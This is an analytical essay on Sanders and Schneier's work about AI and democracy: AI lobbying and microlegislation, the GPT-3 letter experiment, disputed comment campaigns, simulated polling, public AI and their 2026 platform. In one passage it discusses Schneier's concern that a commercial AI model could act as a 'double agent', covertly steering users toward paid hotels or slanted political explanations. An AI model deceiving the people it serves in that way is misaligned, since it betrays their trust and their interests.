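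If the problem is human influence, the old remedies for it should still work. Sanders and Schneier wanted limits on campaign contributions, so that politicians depend less on a few large donors, and fuller disclosure of who pays for lobbying. They also wanted heavier penalties for organizations that benefit when AI impersonates constituents, and did not want ignorance to be an easy excuse. Their main recommendation was to make it easier for people to take part, for example with paid leave to testify before a legislature and childcare at town meetings.

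### Microlegislation

In March 2023, Sanders and Schneier considered what an AI lobbyist might ask for. One possibility was microlegislation, the political scientist Amy McKay's term for small, easily overlooked changes to a law's text that serve a narrow interest. A whole bill can also serve a hidden interest. *How AI Could Write Our Laws* (Sanders and Schneier 2023) cites a 2013 Massachusetts bill that restricted the commercial use of schoolchildren's data. Privacy advocates liked the bill, but Microsoft's lobbyists were behind it and wanted to keep Google Docs out of classrooms.

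McKay had studied 564 amendments to the Affordable Care Act that a Senate committee considered in 2009, and the positions and campaign contributions of 866 lobbying groups. Some lobbyists' comments went directly into amendments, and those amendments were more likely to pass when the groups had given money to senators on the committee. Sanders and Schneier took this as proof that a computer model can predict whether an amendment will pass. The study is weaker evidence than they claimed, because it covers one committee's work on one bill, and finding a pattern in past votes is easier than forecasting new ones.

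Their imagined system has three parts:

- A language model, trained on past bills and amendments, drafts millions of small changes and estimates whether a human reader would notice what each one does.
- An economic model works out how much each change would be worth to the client.
- A graph model of the kind in their 2021 paper plans how to get the best ones passed.

Sanders and Schneier admitted that estimating the value of amendments is harder than drafting them, since software would have to turn legal language into figures an economist could use. In the 2025 tax experiments, models were poor at judging which strategies worked, which suggests the concern was justified.

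They proposed three remedies: narrower bills in place of the huge ones that must pass by a deadline, more time between an amendment and the vote, and a requirement that lobbyists publish what they asked for within days of a meeting. The second proposal is in tension with the Belfer essay of a month earlier, which had warned that longer legislative procedures favor the status quo. A short pause to read amendments would add only a modest delay, but they did not say how long a pause could be before it became harmful.

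### Letters to state legislators

Kreps and Kriner had already tested whether legislators could tell machine-written mail from mail written by people. In 2020 they had students write left-leaning and right-leaning letters on six issues, trained OpenAI's GPT-3 on those letters and had it write more. They then sent 32,398 emails, some by students and some by GPT-3, to about 7,200 state legislators. They measured whether the emails got replies, assuming that a busy office would not answer an obviously machine-written message.

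The response rates for the two kinds of email differed by only two percentage points overall, and were almost identical on gun control and health care. GPT-3's letters got a slightly higher response rate on education, though the difference was not statistically significant, and a rate about four points lower on policing, reproductive rights and taxes. Some letters had obvious mistakes. One began "My name is Rebecca Johnson, and I am a single father", which made at least one legislator suspicious. Current models write far better than GPT-3 and make fewer such mistakes, so the gap would probably be smaller today.

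A reply shows that an office took a letter seriously enough to answer it, but not that the legislator changed position, and five emails spread over several subjects are nothing like a campaign. Kreps and Kriner (2023), in *How AI Threatens Democracy*, were more concerned that mail would stop being useful as evidence. Legislators use it to learn which voters care strongly about an issue, and it works because writing a letter takes effort. If the effort disappears, officials have reason to discount all letters, which would hurt genuine constituents even if no fake letter ever changed a vote.

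Kreps and Kriner were more hopeful about detection than Sanders and Schneier, and cited accuracy of close to 90%. That is too low for public comments. If a detector wrongly flags one genuine letter in ten, an agency that receives 20,000 genuine letters would throw out 2,000 of them.

### Comment campaigns in 2025 and 2026

In the best-documented recent dispute, Southern California's South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people, voted 7–5 in June 2025 against rules that would have put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. More than 20,000 emails opposing the rules had reached the district through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" advocacy platform. Most items on the district's agenda draw fewer than ten comments. The *Los Angeles Times* investigated, and Government Technology republished its report as *AI-Generated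 Comments Swayed California Air Decision*.

Both halves of that headline are in doubt. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that CiviClick's chief executive has denied using AI in this campaign. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* says the district did not conclude that AI had written the comments. The evidence that some of the emails were fake is stronger. District staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders, and three of the five who answered knew nothing about the letters. Several messages under different names came from one address, and one email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule his own agency had drafted. Five replies are too few to estimate how many of the 20,000 were genuine.

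Agency insiders told the *Times* that the emails almost certainly influenced the board's vote. Matt Klink, the consultant who ran the campaign, said they made "a massive difference", but in a sponsored article about his own work. The board also had other reasons to hesitate. By Klink's count, almost 40 local governments opposed the rules. Many residents objected to the cost at the meeting, and the local US attorney had threatened to sue. The emails may have been decisive, since two members changing sides would have reversed the result, but nobody has identified a member whose vote they changed.

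In spring 2026, staff at the Bay Area's air district recommended delaying a similar rule on gas water heaters by a year, after dozens of emails about costs. Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, reported that at least 85 letters came from a software company that uses AI and was working for the Bay Area Council, a business group. The oil company Chevron gave the council about $150,000 in the same quarter, and the council did not say what the money was for. Regulators had noted the apparent local opposition, so the letters probably had some influence, though the delay was only a staff recommendation and not a final rule.

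In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline, sent by a campaign that also used CiviClick, and learned that the supposed senders had never written to them. Kreps and Kriner had treated a reply as a sign that a fake email had passed as real, but these officials discovered the fakes by replying.

None of these campaigns tests the more ambitious half of Sanders and Schneier's argument. Klink said CiviClick knew which local residents would respond to its message, but no one has reported that a model chose which board members to pressure. Private lobbying would also leave much less evidence than 20,000 emails. Sanders and Schneier expected that nobody would be able to tell from the result that a lobbyist had worked with an AI.

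The Southern California dispute led to one definite change in state law, SB 1159. As introduced, the bill said that terms such as "person" and "member of the public" in laws on open meetings and rulemaking do not include AI systems, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1159* (2026). The governor approved the final version on September 30, 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026). But the disputed letters in Los Angeles carried people's names, and redefining "person" does not help an agency determine whether those people had agreed to send them. The penalties for impersonation that Sanders and Schneier proposed in 2023 fit that problem better, and they would not apply to a resident who uses a chatbot to help write down her own opinion.

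## What did they want democracies to do with AI?

Sanders and Schneier wanted governments to use AI to learn what citizens think, and to stop relying on a few large companies for AI. From April 2023, they published proposals for democratic uses of AI alongside their warnings about lobbying. Schneier also argued that companies selling AI assistants should legally owe their users the kind of loyalty a lawyer owes a client. These ideas led to *Rewiring Democracy*, a mostly hopeful book, and then to a more combative political platform in November 2026.

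### Reading the public's letters

In *How Artificial Intelligence Can Aid Democracy* (2023), Schneier, the political scientist Henry Farrell and Sanders called for an AI "developed by government and available to all citizens." In a passage that the Berkman Klein Center quotes, they suggested that states and municipalities experiment first, perhaps with online town halls about local budgets.

In *AI Could Shore Up Democracy*, from June 2023, Sanders and Schneier expected AI to multiply public comments and constituent letters. Software could already group similar comments so that staff could read a summary of the main themes, but a summary leaves out whatever is personal or unusual. They proposed that staff also use a language model to find the comments that don't fit any group. If 10,000 people objected to a new dam because of its cost, and one farmer explained that it would flood the only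 road to a hospital, this second search would find the farmer's comment, which the summary would leave out.

They wrote that as much as 90% of constituent mail consists of mass emails organized by advocacy groups, and that staff mostly ignore them, which encourages the groups to send more. They hoped that citizens would have a reason to write original letters if offices picked them out. But a language model can also invent a person with a striking story, so an agency that rewards such stories would have to check that they came from real people. Southern California's air district struggled to do this.

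### Simulated voters

Officials can also use a model to estimate what the public thinks without waiting for letters. Polls have become harder to run because fewer people agree to answer them. In *Demonstrations of the Potential of AI-based Political Issue Polling*, Sanders, Ulinich and Schneier (2023) tested whether GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, could predict how people would answer poll questions.

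They gave the model an imaginary voter's ideology, age, gender and race, and asked it to write a letter to the editor in that person's voice and give the writer's position as a number. Five ideologies, four age bands, two genders and two racial categories make 80 kinds of voter. The researchers requested 100 letters from each kind on each of seven questions, or 56,000 in all, for about $18. They estimated that a human survey of that size would cost at least a thousand times as much.

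They compared the results with the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 Americans. Across five ideological groups, the simulated and real averages had a correlation of 98% on banning abortion, 97% on approval of the Supreme Court and 67% on importing prescription drugs. With so few groups, a model that puts them in the right order, with roughly the right spacing, will score well even if it gets the level of support wrong. On how safe people feel around police, the correlation was 93%, but the model's averages were off by 38%, mainly because it exaggerated how unsafe liberals feel.

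The model did worse on differences that don't follow ideology. It missed that older Americans feel safer around police than younger ones, and that younger Americans are more opposed to expanding fossil fuel production. It also exaggerated the gap between men and women on banning abortion. Its training data ended in September 2021, five months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It predicted that very liberal Americans would want to stay out of the war, but real respondents of every ideology supported US involvement.

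If 60% of a group supports a policy, a model playing a member of that group may answer "support" every time, so 20 simulated members look unanimous. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, found a partial remedy, which was to ask a newer model, GPT-4o-mini, to estimate what share of the group would give each answer. Across 84 questions and 20 groups, this single request came closer to the human results in 77% of cases.

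The newer method was still less accurate about conservatives. But the researchers could predict about half of the variation in its errors from the question and the group alone, which could help a pollster decide when to pay for real interviews. Some doubt remains because the model's training data ran to October 2023, after the survey was published, and may have included some of its results.

Researchers have found similar limits in other tests. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns report that simulated respondents came within about two points of a real poll on Donald Trump's approval but missed by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Their firm, Verasight, sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. Prolific has a similar interest. Its researchers concluded that simulation suits exploratory work but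 cannot replace measurement, according to Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can't replace human measurement, finds Prolific study*.

*The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) reports that in Singapore, simulated opinion was much less accurate for Malays aged 35 to 44 than for young, male, Chinese or Christian respondents. The Pew Research Center does not simulate public opinion, according to *Pew Research warns AI-generated polling and fake respondents threaten survey accuracy* (2026). The method therefore seems weakest on new issues and less typical groups, which is often where officials most need a poll. Sanders and colleagues never proposed letting simulated voters settle policy, and the Singapore paper recommends using them to supplement human surveys.

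### A service that looks like a friend

These uses of AI are safe only if the AI works for the person or office using it. In his September 2023 talk at the Kennedy School, Schneier argued that commercial AI often would not.

Schneier distinguishes two kinds of trust. People have what he calls interpersonal trust in a friend because they know her character and intentions. Health codes make a restaurant's kitchen predictable, so people can also trust a cook they have never met. He calls this social trust, and it lets millions of strangers deal with one another.

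Schneier argued that companies profit when customers confuse the two, so they use mascots and give their social media accounts personalities. He expected AI to make the confusion much worse, because an assistant talks like a person and needs intimate information about its users to be useful. Someone who thinks of it as a friend is less likely to ask whose interests it serves. It might be what Schneier called a "double agent," recommending a hotel because the hotel paid the assistant's maker, or explaining a political issue in a way that suits the company.

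He wanted governments to regulate the companies. The law requires doctors, lawyers and accountants to act in their clients' interests, as fiduciaries, and he wanted a similar duty for companies that handle people's data through AI assistants. He also wanted laws requiring companies to disclose how they train their models, with penalties large enough to change their behavior. He complained that governments, including the EU, were trying to regulate AIs rather than the people behind them. That was unfair to the EU, whose AI Act places its duties on the organizations that supply and use AI systems.

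A fiduciary duty would clearly rule out a secret hotel commission, though what it would require of a political answer is less clear. A court can decide whether a lawyer cheated a client, but it would struggle to decide whether an explanation of immigration policy served a voter's best interests.

### Public AI

Schneier also wanted public AI, meaning models that universities, nonprofits or governments build for everyone to use. A company's model doesn't count just because it is free or the government has licensed it. An open-source model counts only if the people who run it answer to the public.

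Regulation can restrict companies, but it can't give people another model to use. With a public model, a town could build its own services without accepting a company's hidden instructions. In *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) preferred a public model to Bernie Sanders's proposal that the government acquire stock in AI companies. They feared that the government would then adopt policies to protect its investment.

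Cost is an obvious objection to the federal "Centers for AI Services" proposed in an essay that Schneier's website lists under *Entries Tagged "democracy"*. The agency would be modeled on the one that runs Medicare but closer in size to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which had 3,400 staff and a budget of $1.65 billion in 2023. The essay compares these figures with OpenAI's staff of fewer than 800. Staff numbers are a poor guide to cost, though, because much of the money spent on a leading model goes to chips and electricity.

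Switzerland has tried something smaller. In September 2025 the public universities ETH Zurich and EPFL, together with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, released Apertus, a language model with public weights, training code and data sources. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), far fewer than the largest open models of the time.

Apertus shows that public institutions have the skill to build a working model and can explain openly how they did it, but not that they can keep up with the leading companies. People may not choose a public model that is clearly worse. Apertus also meets only part of Schneier's definition, since publishing its code does not give Swiss voters a say in how the model behaves.

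Giving voters a say over public AI would also give politicians one. In the Berkman Klein Center's *How public AI can strengthen democracy* (2024), Sanders, Schneier and the lawyer Norman Eisen accepted that no AI could please everybody and wanted models that "protect minority rights under majority rule". A government could promise that and still steer its model's answers about the opposition. Openness would make this easier to detect, but someone outside the government would have to look for it.

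### AI in the 2024 elections

In *Six Ways That AI Could Change Politics* (2023), Sanders and Schneier listed milestones that would show AI had changed politics. Among them were a legislature accepting testimony submitted under an AI's own name and an AI-created party whose human candidates win elections. They left out AI changing an election's outcome, because elections have so many causes that nobody would be able to tell whether AI had made the difference.

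Schneier and Sanders (2024), in *The apocalypse that wasn't*, reviewed a year in which 72 countries held elections. A robocall in a fake Joe Biden voice had told New Hampshire voters to stay away from the Democratic primary, and fake audio had spread before Slovakia's 2023 election. Schneier and Sanders saw little sign that such fakes had changed results. *Researchers Find Some Worry, Some Hope for AI in Democracy* (2024) quotes Schneier as saying that the fakes "don't seem to have been determinative" in any election he knew of. This is weak reassurance by the pair's own 2023 reasoning, because a decisive effect could have gone unnoticed.

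They paid more attention to ordinary uses, such as translating speeches and drafting fundraising emails. Their best example was Takahiro Anno, an obscure independent who ran for governor of Tokyo in 2024. An AI avatar answered 8,600 questions from voters on his behalf, and he came fifth of 56 candidates. The avatar may have won him votes through its answers or just because its novelty attracted attention, but it's impossible to tell which from the result.

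Anno later founded a party, Team Mirai, and won a seat in the upper house of Japan's parliament in July 2025. In 2022, Denmark's Synthetic Party had given AI a larger role by putting a chatbot built by an artists' collective at its center, but it didn't collect enough signatures to get on the ballot. Anno used AI to speak to more people but remained the candidate himself, so voters could hold him responsible for what the AI told them.

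### The argument of *Rewiring Democracy*

In *Rewiring Democracy* (2025), Schneier and Sanders apply the same idea to other parts of government. AI could make it easier for people like Anno to run for office. Legislatures often pass broad laws and leave the details to agencies. Schneier and Sanders expect AI to help legislators write more complex laws themselves, which would take some power back from the executive. Agencies could use AI to enforce regulations against companies that are used to avoiding them, and lawyers and judges could use it to work faster. Citizens could use it to organize and to find policies that a divided group can accept.

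Many of these roles appeared in Schneier's *Ten Ways AI Will Change Democracy* (2023), where he often described a danger along with the benefit. An AI that looks for tax cheats will accuse some innocent people, who may struggle to defend themselves if courts assume the computer is right. Cheap legal help could overwhelm the courts with new cases. He thought the only solution might be another AI working for the court, "which doesn't sound like a great idea."

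The book's view of complexity is harder to reconcile with the earlier work. In 2021 Schneier treated the tax code's complexity as a source of loopholes, and in 2023 he and Sanders wanted narrower bills. More detailed laws would leave agencies less to decide, but they would also contain more provisions that could interact in unintended ways. Legislators could have an AI check each bill for loopholes, but they would depend on software both to write laws and to check them.

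Schneier was still concerned with power in an interview published as *Bruce Schneier and Nathan E. Sanders on AI, Power, and the Future of Governance* (2025). He described colleagues in Massachusetts who use AI to help groups agree on policy, and contrasted them with the ruler of Dubai, who has promised to use it for a "comprehensive legislative plan" covering local and federal law. Schneier could not do the same even with a better chatbot, because he has no power to turn its draft into law.

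In Schneier on Security's *Review of Rewiring Democracy*, one reviewer called the book "valuable, wise, and balanced" but noticed that its authors "repeatedly use words like: could, should, must, and can." The wording reflects the book's focus on what AI might do. In an interview with the Plutopia News Network, Schneier replied to skeptics that people often "confuse the evils of AI with the evils of the corporations controlling the AI."

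### When participation becomes too easy

That reply does not address David Altman's argument in *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026) that AI could harm democracy by making participation too easy. Altman, a political scientist in Chile, studies the procedures that let citizens put a law to a popular vote by collecting signatures. He thinks these procedures can work as safety valves for public anger. But an AI could draft the law, find sympathetic voters and organize the signature campaign in days instead of years, leaving little time for public debate. He imagines a European country in 2029 where such a campaign, aided by persona bots in thousands of online forums, wins 58% of the vote for mass deportations.

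The scenario is fictional, and the real cases Altman offers support it only weakly. He writes only that the Slovak recording "potentially" swayed the vote, and he includes the 2016 Brexit referendum, more than six years before ChatGPT. But he and Schneier do differ on what democracy is for. Schneier told Big Think that he thinks of it as an information system that turns individual preferences into a group decision. On that view, reading preferences faster and in more detail is an improvement. Altman gives more weight to deliberation, in which people may change their preferences, and a faster system could leave less room for it.

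The difference matters most for the book's idea of a personal political proxy, an AI that learns a citizen's views and votes on her behalf. In *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) think it could make government more responsive but warn against letting it "erode our democratic instincts." In 2023, Schneier wrote that a proxy would greatly increase voting but further disengage people from politics. The Ukraine result in the polling experiment suggests another risk, since a proxy could confidently apply a citizen's old views to an event that would have changed them.

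Altman's remedies overlap with Schneier's. He wants watermarks on AI-generated content, independent audits and AI platforms run in the public interest.

### The November 2026 platform

By 2026 the authors were writing more about corporate power. Early that year they wanted the midterm debate to cover job losses, the political influence of technology companies and AI's damage to journalism and education, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *As the US midterms approach, AI is going to emerge* (2026). After the midterms, Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *A Three-Point Plan for AI Regulation*, urged Democrats to adopt a platform of limiting the power of the largest technology companies, building AI that serves everyone, and letting people decide where it is used. They addressed only Democrats, although they cited a poll in which 61% of Republicans and 80% of Democrats wanted stricter regulation.

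Schneier and Sanders' plan for curbing big technology companies starts with data centers. Developers would have to match their electricity use with new clean energy and install storage to relieve the grid. States that receive federal energy and economic grants would have to make their cities sign binding agreements with developers that include a minimum yearly payment per megawatt-hour used. The two want to protect towns that must negotiate with far richer companies, and they cite a British developer that secured more than £200 million in public guarantees and then backtracked on a promise to use renewable energy. These rules would make companies pay more of their local costs, but would not change what a chatbot tells a voter or who decides how it behaves.

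The goal of AI that works for everyone is close to Schneier's case for public AI, which he repeated days later in *Reclaiming AI for the Public Good* (Schneier, 2026). He listed public AI with breaking up monopolies, taxing the industry and making AI companies liable for the effects of their products, and added that "as long as money controls politics, very little will get done." The platform therefore also asks Democrats to refuse campaign money from AI billionaires and to bar members of Congress from trading stocks.
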